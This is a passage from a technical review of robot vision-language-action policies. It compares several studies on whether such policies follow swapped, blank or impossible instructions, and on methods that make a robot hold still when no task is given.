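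The same paper removed the instruction in ordinary LIBERO episodes. Average success was 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, 51.7% for π0.5 and 18.5% for π0. The paper describes all three as retaining high performance, which is wrong for π0. On the Object suite, π0 succeeded in 26.8% of episodes without an instruction. However, when LIBERO-CF instructions named a different item in that suite, it touched the original item in 59.4% of episodes. π0 seems to need some instruction to work properly, but it doesn't reliably go for the object the instruction names. A large drop in success under a blank instruction is therefore poor evidence that a policy would follow a different request.

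*When Vision Overrides Language* also mapped where π0.5's gripper closed in 50 trials in Spatial scenes. The grasps clustered tightly around the original object with the original instruction, and were still mostly around it with no instruction. With a new instruction, they spread over both the original object and the requested one. The maps don't include counts, but they suggest that the new instruction moved some grasps away from the object π0.5 would have chosen by default.

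### The same test with world-action models and real robots

*Encoded but Not in Control* (October 2026) used instructions that named each of the five other items in all ten LIBERO-Object scenes. Every item was visible, within reach and present somewhere in the training data. The paper tested two VLA policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA. It also ran the VLA policies on real robots, with six objects in six layouts. In the table, "approached" includes any committed attempt to reach or handle an object. All figures are percentages of trials.

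| Setting | Policy | Approached named object | Approached original object | Completed named task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 | 11.5 | 69.5 |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| | Fast-WAM | 0.5 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 | 5.8 | 74.2 |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 | 3.3 | 90.8 |

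Learning to predict video did not make the world-action models better at following instructions. Both did about as badly as GR00T N1.7 or slightly worse, and clearly worse than π0.5.

Lack of skill can't explain these results. If a robot had tried to pick up the milk and dropped it, the trial would count as an approach to the named object, and there were very few of those. When π0.5 did approach the named object in simulation, it nearly always finished the task. The real-robot results rule out a quirk of the simulator. The same six objects appeared in every real-robot layout, so if the image determined the target, the policies must have been using the arrangement of the objects.

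### Why π0.5's results differ between studies

π0.5 completed the original task in 69.5% of these LIBERO-Object trials, but Xie and Alanwar measured 30%. Two other studies also tested it on this suite:

| Study | Swaps tested | Completed requested task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Vision Overrides Language* | 10 tasks | 5.8% | 66.8% |
| *Encoded but Not in Control* | 5 per scene | 11.5% | 69.5% |
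| Xie and Alanwar | 5 per scene | 28% | 30% |
| Hou and Zhao | 22 tasks | 37.7% | not reported |

Differences in scoring explain only part of the gap. The 86.5% in *Encoded but Not in Control* counts approaches to an object, while Xie and Alanwar's 30% counts completed tasks, so the two figures aren't comparable. Even when both studies count completions, their results on the original task differ by almost 40 percentage points.

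The choice of targets can matter a great deal. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this by recording where the gripper first closed. In LIBERO-Object training, each task's target is in one of only two places. They chose five swaps in which the requested item's usual place differed from the original target's, and ran π0.5 for 200 episodes. The policy first closed its gripper at the requested item's usual place in 157 episodes, although a different item was there. It went to the original target's place in 36 episodes and closed on the requested item in only 2.

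π0.5 was therefore responding to the instruction, but it went to a familiar location instead of the named object. π0 did the same in 197 of 200 episodes. OpenVLA-OFT went to the original target's place in all 100 of its episodes, which is what a policy that ignores the instruction would do.

This affects how to interpret the other studies. Suppose the tester asks for ketchup in the soup scene, and the soup stands where the ketchup stood in the ketchup's training scene. A policy that goes to the ketchup's usual place will pick up the soup and appear to have ignored the instruction. If the ketchup stands there, the same policy will appear to obey, and if a third item stands there, it will complete neither task. Hou and Zhao may have chosen more swaps in which such a policy appears to obey than LIBERO-CF did, though nobody has checked this.

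Target choice is a weaker explanation for the disagreement between *Encoded but Not in Control* and Xie and Alanwar, because both used all five alternatives in each scene and so should have tested the same 50 pairs. Nor would π0.5's behaviour in the runs by Zhang, Li and colleagues easily produce an 86.5% preference for the original object. When the two places differed, π0.5 went to the original target's place in 18% of episodes. To reach 86.5% overall, the two places would have to coincide in a share $s$ of the pairs such that

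$$s+0.18\,(1-s)=0.865,$$

which gives $s\approx 0.84$. But if the places coincided that often, Xie and Alanwar's policy should also have taken the original item in most episodes.

The most likely remaining cause is the checkpoint or the way the software ran it. Both studies used a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO. The two versions behave similarly on Object when the text is unusable, succeeding in 64.9% of episodes with random sentences in one study and 62% to 72% with gibberish or a blank in the other. Any difference between them must therefore be mainly in how they respond to a readable instruction. Running both checkpoints on the same 50 pairs and recording the first object each one grasps would show whether the checkpoints cause the different results.

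Results replicate when the task list and model are the same. Zhang, Li and colleagues reran three of the LIBERO-CF groups with π0.5, and their success rates of 24.7%, 5.6% and 6.5% were within half a percentage point of the original ones. Their score for finding the target in the Spatial group was lower, at 30.3% compared with 39.3%, because they counted only the first time the gripper closed rather than any contact.

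### Random nouns and random sentences

*Encoded but Not in Control* also tested instructions that make no sense in the scene. The "random noun" version replaces object names with words such as "volcano" or "umbrella". The "random sentence" version replaces the whole instruction, for example with a statement that a rusty lamp is resting next to a horse. The table shows success rates on the original task, in per cent. The RoboTwin figures are for its standard, unrandomized version.

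| Benchmark | Instruction | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | Fast-WAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | original | 98.2 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| | random nouns | 96.6 | 94.4 | 92.6 | 83.4 |
| | random sentence | 64.9 | 52.8 | 87.0 | 49.2 |
| LIBERO-Goal | original | 98.0 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| | random nouns | 81.5 | 75.2 | 49.0 | 61.4 |
| | random sentence | 11.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 12.0 |
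| RoboTwin 2.0 | original | 72.8 | 69.5 | 91.9 | 92.9 |
| | random nouns | 60.3 | 58.2 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| | random sentence | 48.9 | 48.4 | 51.0 | 59.6 |

On Goal, the random-sentence scores are close to or below the 10% that a policy would score by always doing the same task. The losses on Object are more surprising because the image is enough to identify the target. Three of the four policies lost at least a third of their successes there.

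GR00T N1.7 completed the original Object task in 90.9% of trials when the instruction named a different item, but in only 52.8% when the instruction was a random sentence. For LingBot-VA the figures were 84.4% and 49.2%. An ordinary request for the wrong item thus disturbed either model much less than a sentence unlike any in training. The policies apparently need familiar text to move competently, even when they don't use it to choose the target.

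Results on RoboTwin support this interpretation. There, the task can also be identified from the scene, yet all four policies lost about a third or more of their successes when given a random sentence. The loss was similar when RoboTwin also varied the clutter, lighting and camera angle. In that setting, the random sentence lowered π0.5's success rate from 71.3% to 47.0%.

The random-noun scores are less informative than they look because many of the original nouns remained in the instructions. For LIBERO, the software replaced only nouns on a 45-word list. The list includes "basket" and "butter" but not "ketchup", "milk" or "juice", so the ketchup instruction still told the robot to pick up the ketchup, and only "basket" was replaced with a random noun. "Stove" isn't on the list either, so "turn on the stove" didn't change. π0.5's 81.5% on Goal may therefore show how well it can identify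 a task from the remaining words, and doesn't show that it can do without the nouns.

### Instructions that contradict the scene

A request can also be impossible. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, built a benchmark called ICBench by changing a word or two in the instructions for 30 LIBERO tasks. They might ask for a white bowl when all the bowls are black, or for the wine bottle to go under the cabinet when it can only go on top. They measure a policy's "linguistic grounding score" as

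$$\text{LGS}=\text{success with the normal instruction}-\text{success with the impossible one},$$

where success always means completing the original task. By their reasoning, a policy that understands the instruction should fail or refuse, so its score should be high.

The scores were mostly close to zero. Across the three suites tested, π0.5 still completed the original task in 88.2% to 97.8% of episodes, OpenVLA-OFT in 90.2% to 99.8% and π0 in 76.4% to 98.2%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call this "linguistic blindness". Their results for the Goal suite, shown here as success in per cent, suggest a narrower conclusion:

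| What contradicts the scene | π0 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 95.8 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| the object's description | 90.2 | 93.8 | 97.8 |
| the destination's description | 84.4 | 90.4 | 98.2 |
| both descriptions | 88.2 | 94.2 | 98.4 |
| the spatial relation | 76.4 | 93.6 | 90.2 |

OpenVLA-OFT scored above 90% on Goal, so it must have ignored the false detail about the bowl's colour and used the rest of the sentence. The Goal scene had only one bowl, so the policy had little need to learn to use its colour during training.

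Picking up the black bowl when asked for a white one is also not clearly a mistake, since a person might well do the same if there were no white bowl. And LIBERO contains no demonstrations of refusing an instruction. Asking for a colour that isn't there is therefore a weaker test of obedience than asking for a different object on the table, because the robot could carry out the second request.

Another weakness of the score is that anything that breaks the policy raises it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues propose a method that shifts the network's attention towards the words of the instruction. It cut π0's success on Goal from 76.4% to 36.4% when the instruction contained an impossible spatial relation, while success with normal instructions stayed at about 96%. The method therefore didn't break the policy in general, but the drop doesn't show whether the robot stopped, fumbled or carried out another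 of the nine tasks.

### Disregard or lack of training

Hou and Zhao changed one part of the instruction at a time in their benchmark, LangGap (March 2026). It adds 59 feasible tasks to LIBERO's existing layouts. π0.5 completed 93.8% of episodes on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones, with 20 episodes per task. The result depended heavily on what they changed:

| Change | New tasks | π0.5 success |
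|---|---|---|
| the action (opening a drawer instead of moving a bowl) | 3 | 31.7% |
| the kind of object to move | 38 | 29.3% |
| which of two identical bowls to move | 5 | 11.0% |
| where to put the object | 13 | 0.0% |

The zero success rate for new destinations comes from 260 episodes. Most of these tasks were in Spatial scenes, where the bowl always goes on the plate in training. π0.5 also learns to put a bowl on a stove and on a cabinet, but in the Goal scene. So it has some practice at the movement, but not with the furniture in the Spatial scenes.

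Hou and Zhao then trained π0.5 on some of the new tasks. After training on a single task with 56 demonstrations, its success rate on that task rose from 3.75% (0% in their abstract) to 90%. This shows that the arm can physically do the task, but not that the policy follows the instruction. Hou and Zhao attribute the result to memorization.

Training on five new tasks and one original task together better tested whether the policy could learn to choose. Success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%, but reached only 4% when Hou and Zhao added the other 39 original tasks to the training data. They conclude that current VLA models have a fundamental difficulty with diverse instructions.

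The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Policies routinely learn the ten Goal tasks from fewer than 500 demonstrations and then follow swapped instructions almost perfectly. Hou and Zhao's training may have been at fault. In another run, they trained π0.5 on 16 new tasks with about 2,400 demonstrations, and its success rate on those tasks fell from 26.2% to 6.2%. They attribute the drop to the loss of patterns learned from the original tasks, but a policy that had learned the 16 tasks from the new demonstrations would not have needed those patterns.

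A different approach is to strengthen the instruction's influence without teaching the requested tasks. *When Vision Overrides Language* computes one action with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a=a_{\text{uncond}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{cond}}-a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

Setting $\omega=1$ gives the ordinary policy. With $\omega=1.5$, π0.5 touched the requested object in 40.5% of LIBERO-CF episodes, up from 30.8%, and completed the requested task in 16.8%, up from 13.2%. When a separately trained vision-only policy supplied $a_{\text{uncond}}$, the figures rose to 46.3% and 21.7%. Neither version used new demonstrations of the requested tasks, so some of π0.5's earlier failures must have occurred because the instruction had too little influence, not because the policy lacked the skill. However, in the runs by Zhang, Li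 and colleagues, the version without the separately trained policy lowered π0.5's success on ordinary LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%.

A policy can fail at a familiar request in a familiar scene if the request comes partway through an episode. *Heed* (2026) tested this by changing the instruction during Goal episodes. Its GR00T N1.7 checkpoint solved 81 or 82 of 100 episodes when it had the instruction from the start, but completed the new task in only 4.4% of episodes after a switch. Most often it completed only the old task. The new instruction may have so little effect because, once the arm is moving toward the bowl, the image indicates the task almost as clearly as it does in an Object scene. Some of the failures could also reflect a lack of skill, since the new task has to begin from an arm position that its demonstrations don't include.

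### Real robots that do switch targets

In the real-robot trials in *Encoded but Not in Control*, the robot almost never switched targets, but π0.5 did much better in other real scenes. *When Vision Overrides Language* fine-tuned it on a Franka arm with 20 demonstrations of one main task per scene. Most alternative tasks had a single demonstration, and those with unfamiliar objects had none. Each instruction was tested in ten trials, with the objects moved between trials.

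| Main task | Instruction | Went for requested object | Went for main object |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the Coke | Sprite | 10 | 0 |
| | Fanta | 9 | 1 |
| pick up the tape | mustard | 6 | 3 |
| | Pringles | 8 | 0 |
| pick up the cup | Rubik's Cube | 6 | 1 |
| | basketball | 7 | 3 |
| pick up the middle cup | left cup | 2 | 8 |
| | right cup | 3 | 7 |

When the objects had different names, π0.5 went for the requested one in 46 of 60 trials, including 13 of 20 for the cube and the basketball, which were not in its fine-tuning data. With three identical cups, where only "left" or "right" identified the target, it went for the requested cup in 5 of 20 trials. The starting checkpoint, which had already been trained on many recordings from the same kind of robot, may explain part of the difference from the other real-robot study. The single demonstrations and the changing positions may also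 have helped, since both weaken the link between a scene and one target.

Adding one or two demonstrations of an alternative task sometimes made π0.5 much more successful at it. When asked to put a cup in the basket, π0.5 succeeded in none of ten trials with no demonstrations of that task, two with one demonstration and eight with two. For the left cup, the counts were zero, one and four. For the right cup, they were zero, three and two, which is not a steady gain. Ten trials per condition are too few for a precise estimate, but the basket result suggests that π0.5 can learn several tasks in one scene.

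The habit also affects when the robot stops. The researchers trained π0.5 on "put the apple on the tray and then put the banana on the tray", then asked only for the apple. In eight of ten trials, it put the banana on the tray as well. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain this, since the robot only had to stop after the first step.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested π0 on another real-world task, putting a blue cube in an open drawer. They report that it frequently did this even when the instruction described a cube that wasn't in the scene, but they give no counts. None of these studies tested π0.7, the larger generalist policy that Physical Intelligence presented in April 2026, so they don't show whether it would switch targets when asked.

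## What policies do when no task is given

A swapped instruction always describes something the robot could try to do. In everyday use, a robot can also receive text with no usable request, for example when a speech recogniser drops a command or picks up a remark from a nearby conversation. Scores on the designated task, such as the 12% or less that Grant and colleagues measured on Goal with an empty string, don't show whether the robot waits, fumbles or completes another task. Jang and colleagues designed their October 2026 study to distinguish these outcomes.

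### Nine kinds of instruction and four outcomes

Jang and colleagues tested π0.5, SmolVLA, Evo-1, the world-action model Fast-WAM and two checkpoints of GR00T N1.7. One GR00T checkpoint is NVIDIA's public one for the Goal suite. The researchers made the other by fine-tuning a different public checkpoint on 200 Goal demonstrations.

Three of their nine instruction conditions name a task that the robot can do: the designated task's own instruction, a paraphrase of it, and another task's instruction. The other six do not:

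- an empty string
- "do something"
- "xxx"
- unrelated remarks, such as "the coffee is hot"
- requests involving absent objects, such as "turn on the television"
- impossible requests involving objects that are present, such as "paint the cabinet red"

All six checkpoints received the original instruction, the empty string, "do something" and "xxx". Only GR00T checkpoints received the rest.

Each episode has one of four outcomes. In a completion, the robot finishes any of the ten tasks. In an attempt, it finishes no task, but its gripper touches an object or fixture. In motion without contact, the gripper moves at least 5 cm without touching anything. Anything less is a non-start. The 5 cm threshold allows for small drift, since an arm holding still moves a few millimetres at most.

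Because all conditions share the same 200 initial states and random seeds, Jang and colleagues can compare two instructions by counting the states in which exactly one of them led to a given outcome. If the instructions had the same effect, those states would divide about evenly between the two. For the retrained GR00T, they compared how often the robot completed a certain task when the instruction named it and when the instruction was empty. The results differed in 180 states, and in 179 of them the robot completed the task only when the instruction named it. The probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is

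$$p=2\cdot\frac{\binom{180}{0}+\binom{180}{1}}{2^{180}}\approx 2\times 10^{-52}.$$

### Every checkpoint moved in every episode

The table shows the main results as a percentage of 200 episodes:

| Checkpoint | Original instruction: designated task | Empty: designated task | Empty: any task | "do something": any task | "xxx": any task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 9.0 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 86.5 |
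| GR00T N1.7, retrained | 92.5 | 6.5 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 63.0 |
| Evo-1 | 92.0 | 5.0 | 56.5 | 68.0 | 64.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's | 96.0 | 3.0 | 43.5 | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5 | 2.5 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 34.0 |
| SmolVLA | 75.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

With an empty instruction, every checkpoint started acting in every episode, and the gripper touched something in at least 98% of each checkpoint's episodes. Five of the six checkpoints completed a task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes.

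The usual score counts only the designated task, so it misses most of these completions for all five policies. If the starting state had no influence on which task a policy chose, one completed task in ten would be the designated one by chance. With an empty instruction, that predicts about 19 designated-task completions for π0.5 (the actual count was 18), 13 for the retrained GR00T (13), 11 for Evo-1 (10), 9 for NVIDIA's GR00T (6) and 6 for Fast-WAM (5). With no usable instruction, designated-task success on Goal is therefore roughly any-task completion divided by ten, and is not evidence that the policy recognised the designated task.

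### Different checkpoints, different default tasks

Xie and Alanwar had already seen OpenVLA-OFT fall back on turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. Jang and colleagues found other defaults in the same kitchen. The table shows how many of the 200 episodes ended in each checkpoint's most frequent task:

| Checkpoint | Most frequent task with an empty instruction | Empty | "do something" | "xxx" |
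|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | bowl on the plate | 119 | 99 | 70 |
| Evo-1 | bowl on the plate | 70 | 41 | 78 |
| Fast-WAM | bowl on the plate | 53 | 72 | 57 |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's | bowl on top of the cabinet | 45 | 43 | 46 |
| GR00T N1.7, retrained | wine bottle on the rack | 52 | no count given | no count given |

The retrained GR00T also turned on the stove in 45 episodes with an empty instruction, and the same two tasks were its most frequent with the other two inputs. All checkpoints started from identical states, so the differences must come from the checkpoints themselves, and the image of this kitchen doesn't determine a goal on its own.

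Jang and colleagues report that each checkpoint keeps the same most frequent task whether the input is empty, "do something" or "xxx". Their counts show a narrow exception for Evo-1, which put the bowl on the stove 42 times and on the plate 41 times when given "do something". π0.5 put the bowl on the plate, its most frequent task, in 119 episodes with an empty string but only 70 with "xxx", although it completed nearly as many tasks overall.

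Without an instruction, a policy tends to perform a default task, but chance plays a large part in what it does. When Jang and colleagues reran the GR00T checkpoints with an empty instruction and different random noise, the same initial state led to the same outcome in only 47% to 65% of cases.

The defaults are also more lopsided than the training data. An ideal imitator that had learned to act without an instruction would choose each of the ten tasks about equally often, yet π0.5 chose one of them in 60% of episodes. This is possibly because an empty string still produces an internal signal, which may resemble the one for a particular instruction. Nobody has tested this for these checkpoints.

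A policy can reach for the same object first in most episodes without finishing a task. With an empty instruction, Fast-WAM touched the bowl first in 186 of 200 episodes but completed a task in only 61. The policy may keep changing destination each time it plans new movements, though the published counts can't confirm this.

SmolVLA is the most extreme case. With an empty instruction, it touched the stove first in 198 episodes but turned it on in only 5. With "do something", it touched nothing in 153 episodes, but the arm still moved, typically by 42 cm at its furthest point. SmolVLA was also the weakest checkpoint with proper instructions, so its completion rate could be low either because it has no default task or because it executes one poorly. The repeated trips to the stove suggest poor execution. They also show that a low completion rate does not mean a robot will stay still.

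### Choosing a task and deciding to start

The two GR00T checkpoints, which had followed swapped instructions in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes, also received six impossible commands, including painting the cabinet, eating the cream cheese and throwing the bowl at the wall. Neither checkpoint held still in any of 400 episodes. The retrained one completed some task in 61.0% of them and NVIDIA's in 73.0%. When requests involved absent objects, the retrained checkpoint still completed a task in 63.5% of episodes.

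*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark for robot agents, also requires an agent to abstain when a request needs an ability the robot lacks or assumes something the scene contradicts. By that standard, a robot that is asked to paint the cabinet and instead puts the bowl on the plate has made a mistake, even if it places the bowl well.

Jang and colleagues conclude that the instruction selects the task but doesn't control whether the robot starts. The evidence about starting is strong for this kitchen, because all six original checkpoints moved the robot with every text tested. The evidence about selection comes from two checkpoints with the same architecture, but Ide and colleagues' instruction swaps on eight other policies support the same conclusion.

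The instruction clearly affects whether the robot finishes a task, even if it never prevents the robot from moving. Fast-WAM completed a task in 95.5% of episodes with the original instructions and 30.5% with an empty one. NVIDIA's GR00T did so in 96.5% with the original instructions, 43.5% with an empty one, and 73.0% with impossible commands. These results don't fit well with the paper's stronger claim that the scene, and not the instruction, determines whether a task is executed at all. The experiments also used only one kitchen layout, so they couldn't measure the effect of changing the scene.

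One proposed explanation for the constant motion is that the training data lacks samples in which the policy should hold still, since a policy can output zero motion as easily as any other action.

### Three attempts to make the robot wait

An obvious safeguard is to block the motors whenever the instruction is empty. Jang and colleagues estimated from their recorded episodes that this would prevent everything that happened with an empty string, but would not block "do something" or "xxx". With those inputs, the number of tasks each checkpoint completed out of 200 differed by at most 23 from the number it completed with an empty string. They therefore tried three methods that might also handle meaningless text.

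The simplest approach was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. Another was a gate that compares the policy's planned action with its plan for an empty instruction. The table shows how each affected success with the original instructions, and how often the gate kept the robot still when the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx". All figures are percentages.

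| Checkpoint | Success, no safeguard | Success with prefix | Success with gate | Held still by gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 73.5 | 66.0–100 |
| GR00T N1.7, retrained | 92.5 | 88.0 | 91.5 | 98.5–100 |
| Evo-1 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 87.5 | 100 |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's | 96.0 | 94.5 | 97.0 | 99.0–100 |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5 | 82.0 | 95.5 | 96.0–100 |
| SmolVLA | 75.5 | 1.0 | 67.5 | 100 |

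The prefix never kept a policy from starting, and NVIDIA's GR00T, Fast-WAM and Evo-1 each completed more unrequested tasks with it. Jang and colleagues infer that the policies treat the sentence as a cue for choosing a task. They tried only one wording of the prefix. Another might work better, but these policies had never been trained on a conditional command.

SmolVLA's arm kept moving when a prefix told it not to, so its drop in success from 75.5% to 1.0% does not show that it obeyed. Ide and colleagues had earlier seen almost the same drop, to 2.4%, when they added eight meaningless adverbs to Goal instructions. The prefix also has eight words, so the extra text alone could explain the loss.

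The gate works on the first chunk of actions in an episode. The policy produces one chunk for the given instruction and another for an empty string, from the same image and the same random noise. The gate then computes the average distance between them,

$$d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N}\left\lVert\frac{a_h^{\ell}-a_h^{\varnothing}}{\sigma}\right\rVert_2,$$

where $N$ is the number of actions in a chunk, $a_h^{\ell}$ and $a_h^{\varnothing}$ are the actions planned with and without the instruction, and $\sigma$ is the usual spread of each part of the action. If $d$ is above a threshold, the episode goes ahead. If not, the arm stays still until the episode ends. To set the threshold, Jang and colleagues measured how much a policy's chunks differ when only the random noise changes, and took the value that 95% of those differences fall below.

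For the retrained GR00T, the median distance was 0.227 for "do something" and 0.175 for "xxx", both below the gate's threshold of 1.179. The median for the original instructions was 2.670, so the gate could easily separate them from the other two. It worked similarly for four other checkpoints.

For π0.5, the gate failed in both directions, blocking 22.0% of the original instructions and letting through 34.0% of the "xxx" episodes. The blocked instructions came mainly from three tasks, including π0.5's default, putting the bowl on the plate. This points to a basic weakness of the method. If a user asks for the task that the policy would do anyway, the instruction changes the plan little, and the gate may block a valid request as if it were empty. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gate did not lower Fast-WAM's success, and Fast-WAM has the same default task.

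The gate also has to be applied at the start of an episode. For the retrained GR00T, Jang and colleagues compared the action chunks produced for all ten original instructions from the same image. At the first image, 11.1% of the pairs were closer together than the threshold. By step 75, when the robot had usually touched an object, 94.6% were. After that point the instruction has little effect on the next movement, which also helps explain why policies rarely switch tasks partway through an episode.

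The paper reports that none of the three methods stopped the robot when it was given requests it couldn't carry out. But its experiments tested the prefix and the gate only with the original instructions, the empty string, "do something" and "xxx". The gate would probably let many impossible commands through, because it checks whether the text changes the plan, not whether the plan makes sense.

Their remaining method changes the training data. They repeated the fine-tuning of the retrained GR00T with three random seeds, but in 15% of samples they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and set the correct action to holding still. The new checkpoints never completed a task in 1,800 episodes where the instruction was an empty string, "do something" or "xxx", whereas the version trained without these samples had done so in more than 60% of episodes.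 Success with the original instructions stayed between 91.5% and 95.0%. These results support their explanation that the lack of waiting examples is part of the problem.

Keeping the arm in place was less reliable. Across those three inputs and a set of new neutral sentences, the non-start rate was 87.5% to 100% for one seed, 25.0% to 81.0% for another and 1.0% to 57.0% for the last. The 5 cm threshold somewhat exaggerates the difference between seeds. In episodes without contact, the arm typically drifted about 3 cm with the best seed and 4 to 8 cm with the others. This drift builds up from small movements over 300 steps, or 15 seconds, so even the best checkpoint might cross the threshold in a longer episode.

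The more serious failure came with requests that named absent objects. All three checkpoints moved every time and completed a task in 66% to 70% of episodes, about as often as the version without the extra samples. They had learned to stay still when the text didn't look like a request, but not when the request was impossible. This again follows from the training data, in which every sentence that looked like a task came with a demonstration of one.

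### When acting without a task counts as success

Jang and colleagues count any task completed without a usable request as a fault. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, from January 2026, treats much the same behaviour as a strength. In its "do something" test, it presents higher designated-task success as greater robustness. Its steering method raises π0's average from 26.25% to 62.50%. The table gives the results by suite, in per cent, and adds an imaginary policy that ignores language but makes no errors of movement:

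| Policy | Goal | Spatial | Long | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2.2 | 29.2 | 30.2 | 43.4 | 26.25 |
| π0 with steering | 5.4 | 79.0 | 69.4 | 96.2 | 62.50 |
| π0.5 | 10.8 | 47.8 | 72.8 | 56.2 | 46.90 |
| π0.5 with steering | 9.2 | 86.6 | 81.4 | 99.2 | 69.10 |
| ignores language, no errors | 10 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 75 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the three suites in which the task can usually be inferred from the scene. On the Goal suite, π0 gains three points and π0.5 loses nearly two. Steering moves the policies' scores closer to that of a policy that ignores language, which is odd because the method is meant to strengthen the influence of language.

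The steering formula can't explain the improvement on its own. Like the one in *When Vision Overrides Language*, it exaggerates the difference that the instruction makes, here by a factor $\gamma$. If the instruction is itself blank, both scores being compared are $s(a\mid o,\varnothing)$, the score of an action without an instruction, and the difference disappears:

$$s(a\mid o,\varnothing)+\gamma\,\big[s(a\mid o,\varnothing)-s(a\mid o,\varnothing)\big]=s(a\mid o,\varnothing).$$

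Steering should therefore change nothing when the instruction is blank, yet π0's average with a blank instruction rose from 25.20% to 63.40%. Varying $\gamma$ between 1.25 and 3.0 changed that score by less than three points. A difference in training probably explains the rise. Methods of this type usually blank the instruction in some training samples so that the network learns to predict sensibly without it. If those samples keep their demonstrated actions, the policy learns to carry out the scene's usual task when the text is missing. Jang and colleagues also blanked some instructions in training, but paired the blanks with holding still and got the opposite behaviour.

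When told to "do something", steered π0 completes the usual task in 96.2% of Object episodes, more than twice as often as ordinary π0. This doesn't match the paper's discussion of limitations, which warns that a steered policy may hesitate or do nothing with that instruction and suggests that this prevents "unsafe autopilot behaviors". Steered π0 might hesitate more on Goal, where its low score could mean either inaction or a different task, but the test doesn't record which.

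Whether 96.2% is good depends on what the person probably wanted. At a packing station where the robot only does one job, a garbled command most likely refers to that job, so a robot that carries on is useful. Jang and colleagues similarly write that completing a task without an instruction would be the intended behaviour in suites where the scene alone determines the task, but that the permission to act should be explicit and not hidden in the policy's weights.

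An Object scene isn't much like that packing station, because only the training data makes one of its six items the obvious choice. A person who says "do something" in an Object scene hasn't asked for the salad dressing. The score is still a fair measure of whether strange text disrupts the robot's movements, and such text badly disrupted those of ordinary π0. But it is a misleading measure of how well a policy responds to language, because a robot that always waited for a clearer request would score 0%.

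## What the policy encodes about an instruction it does not follow

When π0.5 receives a request for ketchup and picks up the soup instead, the network has still processed the word "ketchup". Several studies have examined how far information about the instruction travels through such policies. A policy represents the instruction and the image as a sequence of vectors, one per token, and updates them layer by layer, using attention to pass information between tokens. In π0.5, the action expert uses the vision-language model's vectors at every layer. The instruction could lose its influence in the vision-language model, in the action expert, or between the two.

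*Encoded but Not in Control* found that four policies nearly always went for the usual item on the Object suite. It also reports several measurements of what happens inside the policies, but these are only observational. Other groups have removed or overwritten parts of the network and recorded what the robot did, which is better evidence of cause.

### Action predictions that shift with the words

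For the first measurement, the researchers took one successful Object episode per model. At every point where the policy planned new movements, they reran the planning with a different instruction while keeping the image, robot state and random noise the same. They used the model's own output step to turn its intermediate vectors into actions, then computed the mean squared difference between these actions and those predicted for the original instruction.

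In all four models, the predictions generally changed least with the name of an absent object, more with the name of another visible object, and most with a random sentence. So the text affects the planned movements even in policies that almost never switch targets.

The measure gives the size of a change but not its direction. A large difference could mean that the arm starts towards the ketchup, or only that unfamiliar text disturbs its movement. The second reading fits the random sentences, which name no target in the scene and also lowered success rates the most. The differences grew towards the later steps of turning noise into a movement, but some growth is automatic because each plan builds on its own previous step. Checking whether the new plan pointed towards the named object would have been more informative.

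### Reading the target's name from the instruction

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of a network's internal values. The researchers combined each of the ten Object scenes with six possible targets to make 60 cases, and built 36 more from real scenes. They averaged the vectors of the instruction's tokens for each case, then trained a probe to predict the named target from these averages. The probe was almost always right on held-out cases, for both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning.

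That is what one should expect. Every instruction has the form "pick up the … and place it in the basket", and only the name differs. Before the first layer, the average vector is

$$\bar h=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{w\in\text{frame}}e_w+\sum_{w\in\text{name}}e_w\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $e_w$ is the vector for token $w$. The first sum is the same for every instruction and the second depends only on the name, so a probe could tell the ten names apart before the network had done any work. Each layer then adds to these vectors instead of replacing them, which tends to keep the name readable.

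The result rules out one unlikely explanation, that the network erases the name from the instruction tokens. The paper says that high accuracy does not establish that the policy uses the information or connects the name to the right object in the image. A probe on the action expert's vectors would be a better test, because the name isn't part of the action expert's own input.

A second probe on the same vectors identified the scene almost perfectly. Each item appears in six of the ten scenes, so guessing from the text alone would be right only one time in six. Information from the image must therefore have reached the instruction's tokens. But this was already true before fine-tuning, so it can't explain the failure by itself.

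Grant and colleagues probed π0.5's action expert on the Goal suite. They could decode the goal from it with at most 66.4% accuracy, compared with 76.4% from the vision-language model. Even the 66.4% could come from the image or the arm's movement, which soon reveal the task.

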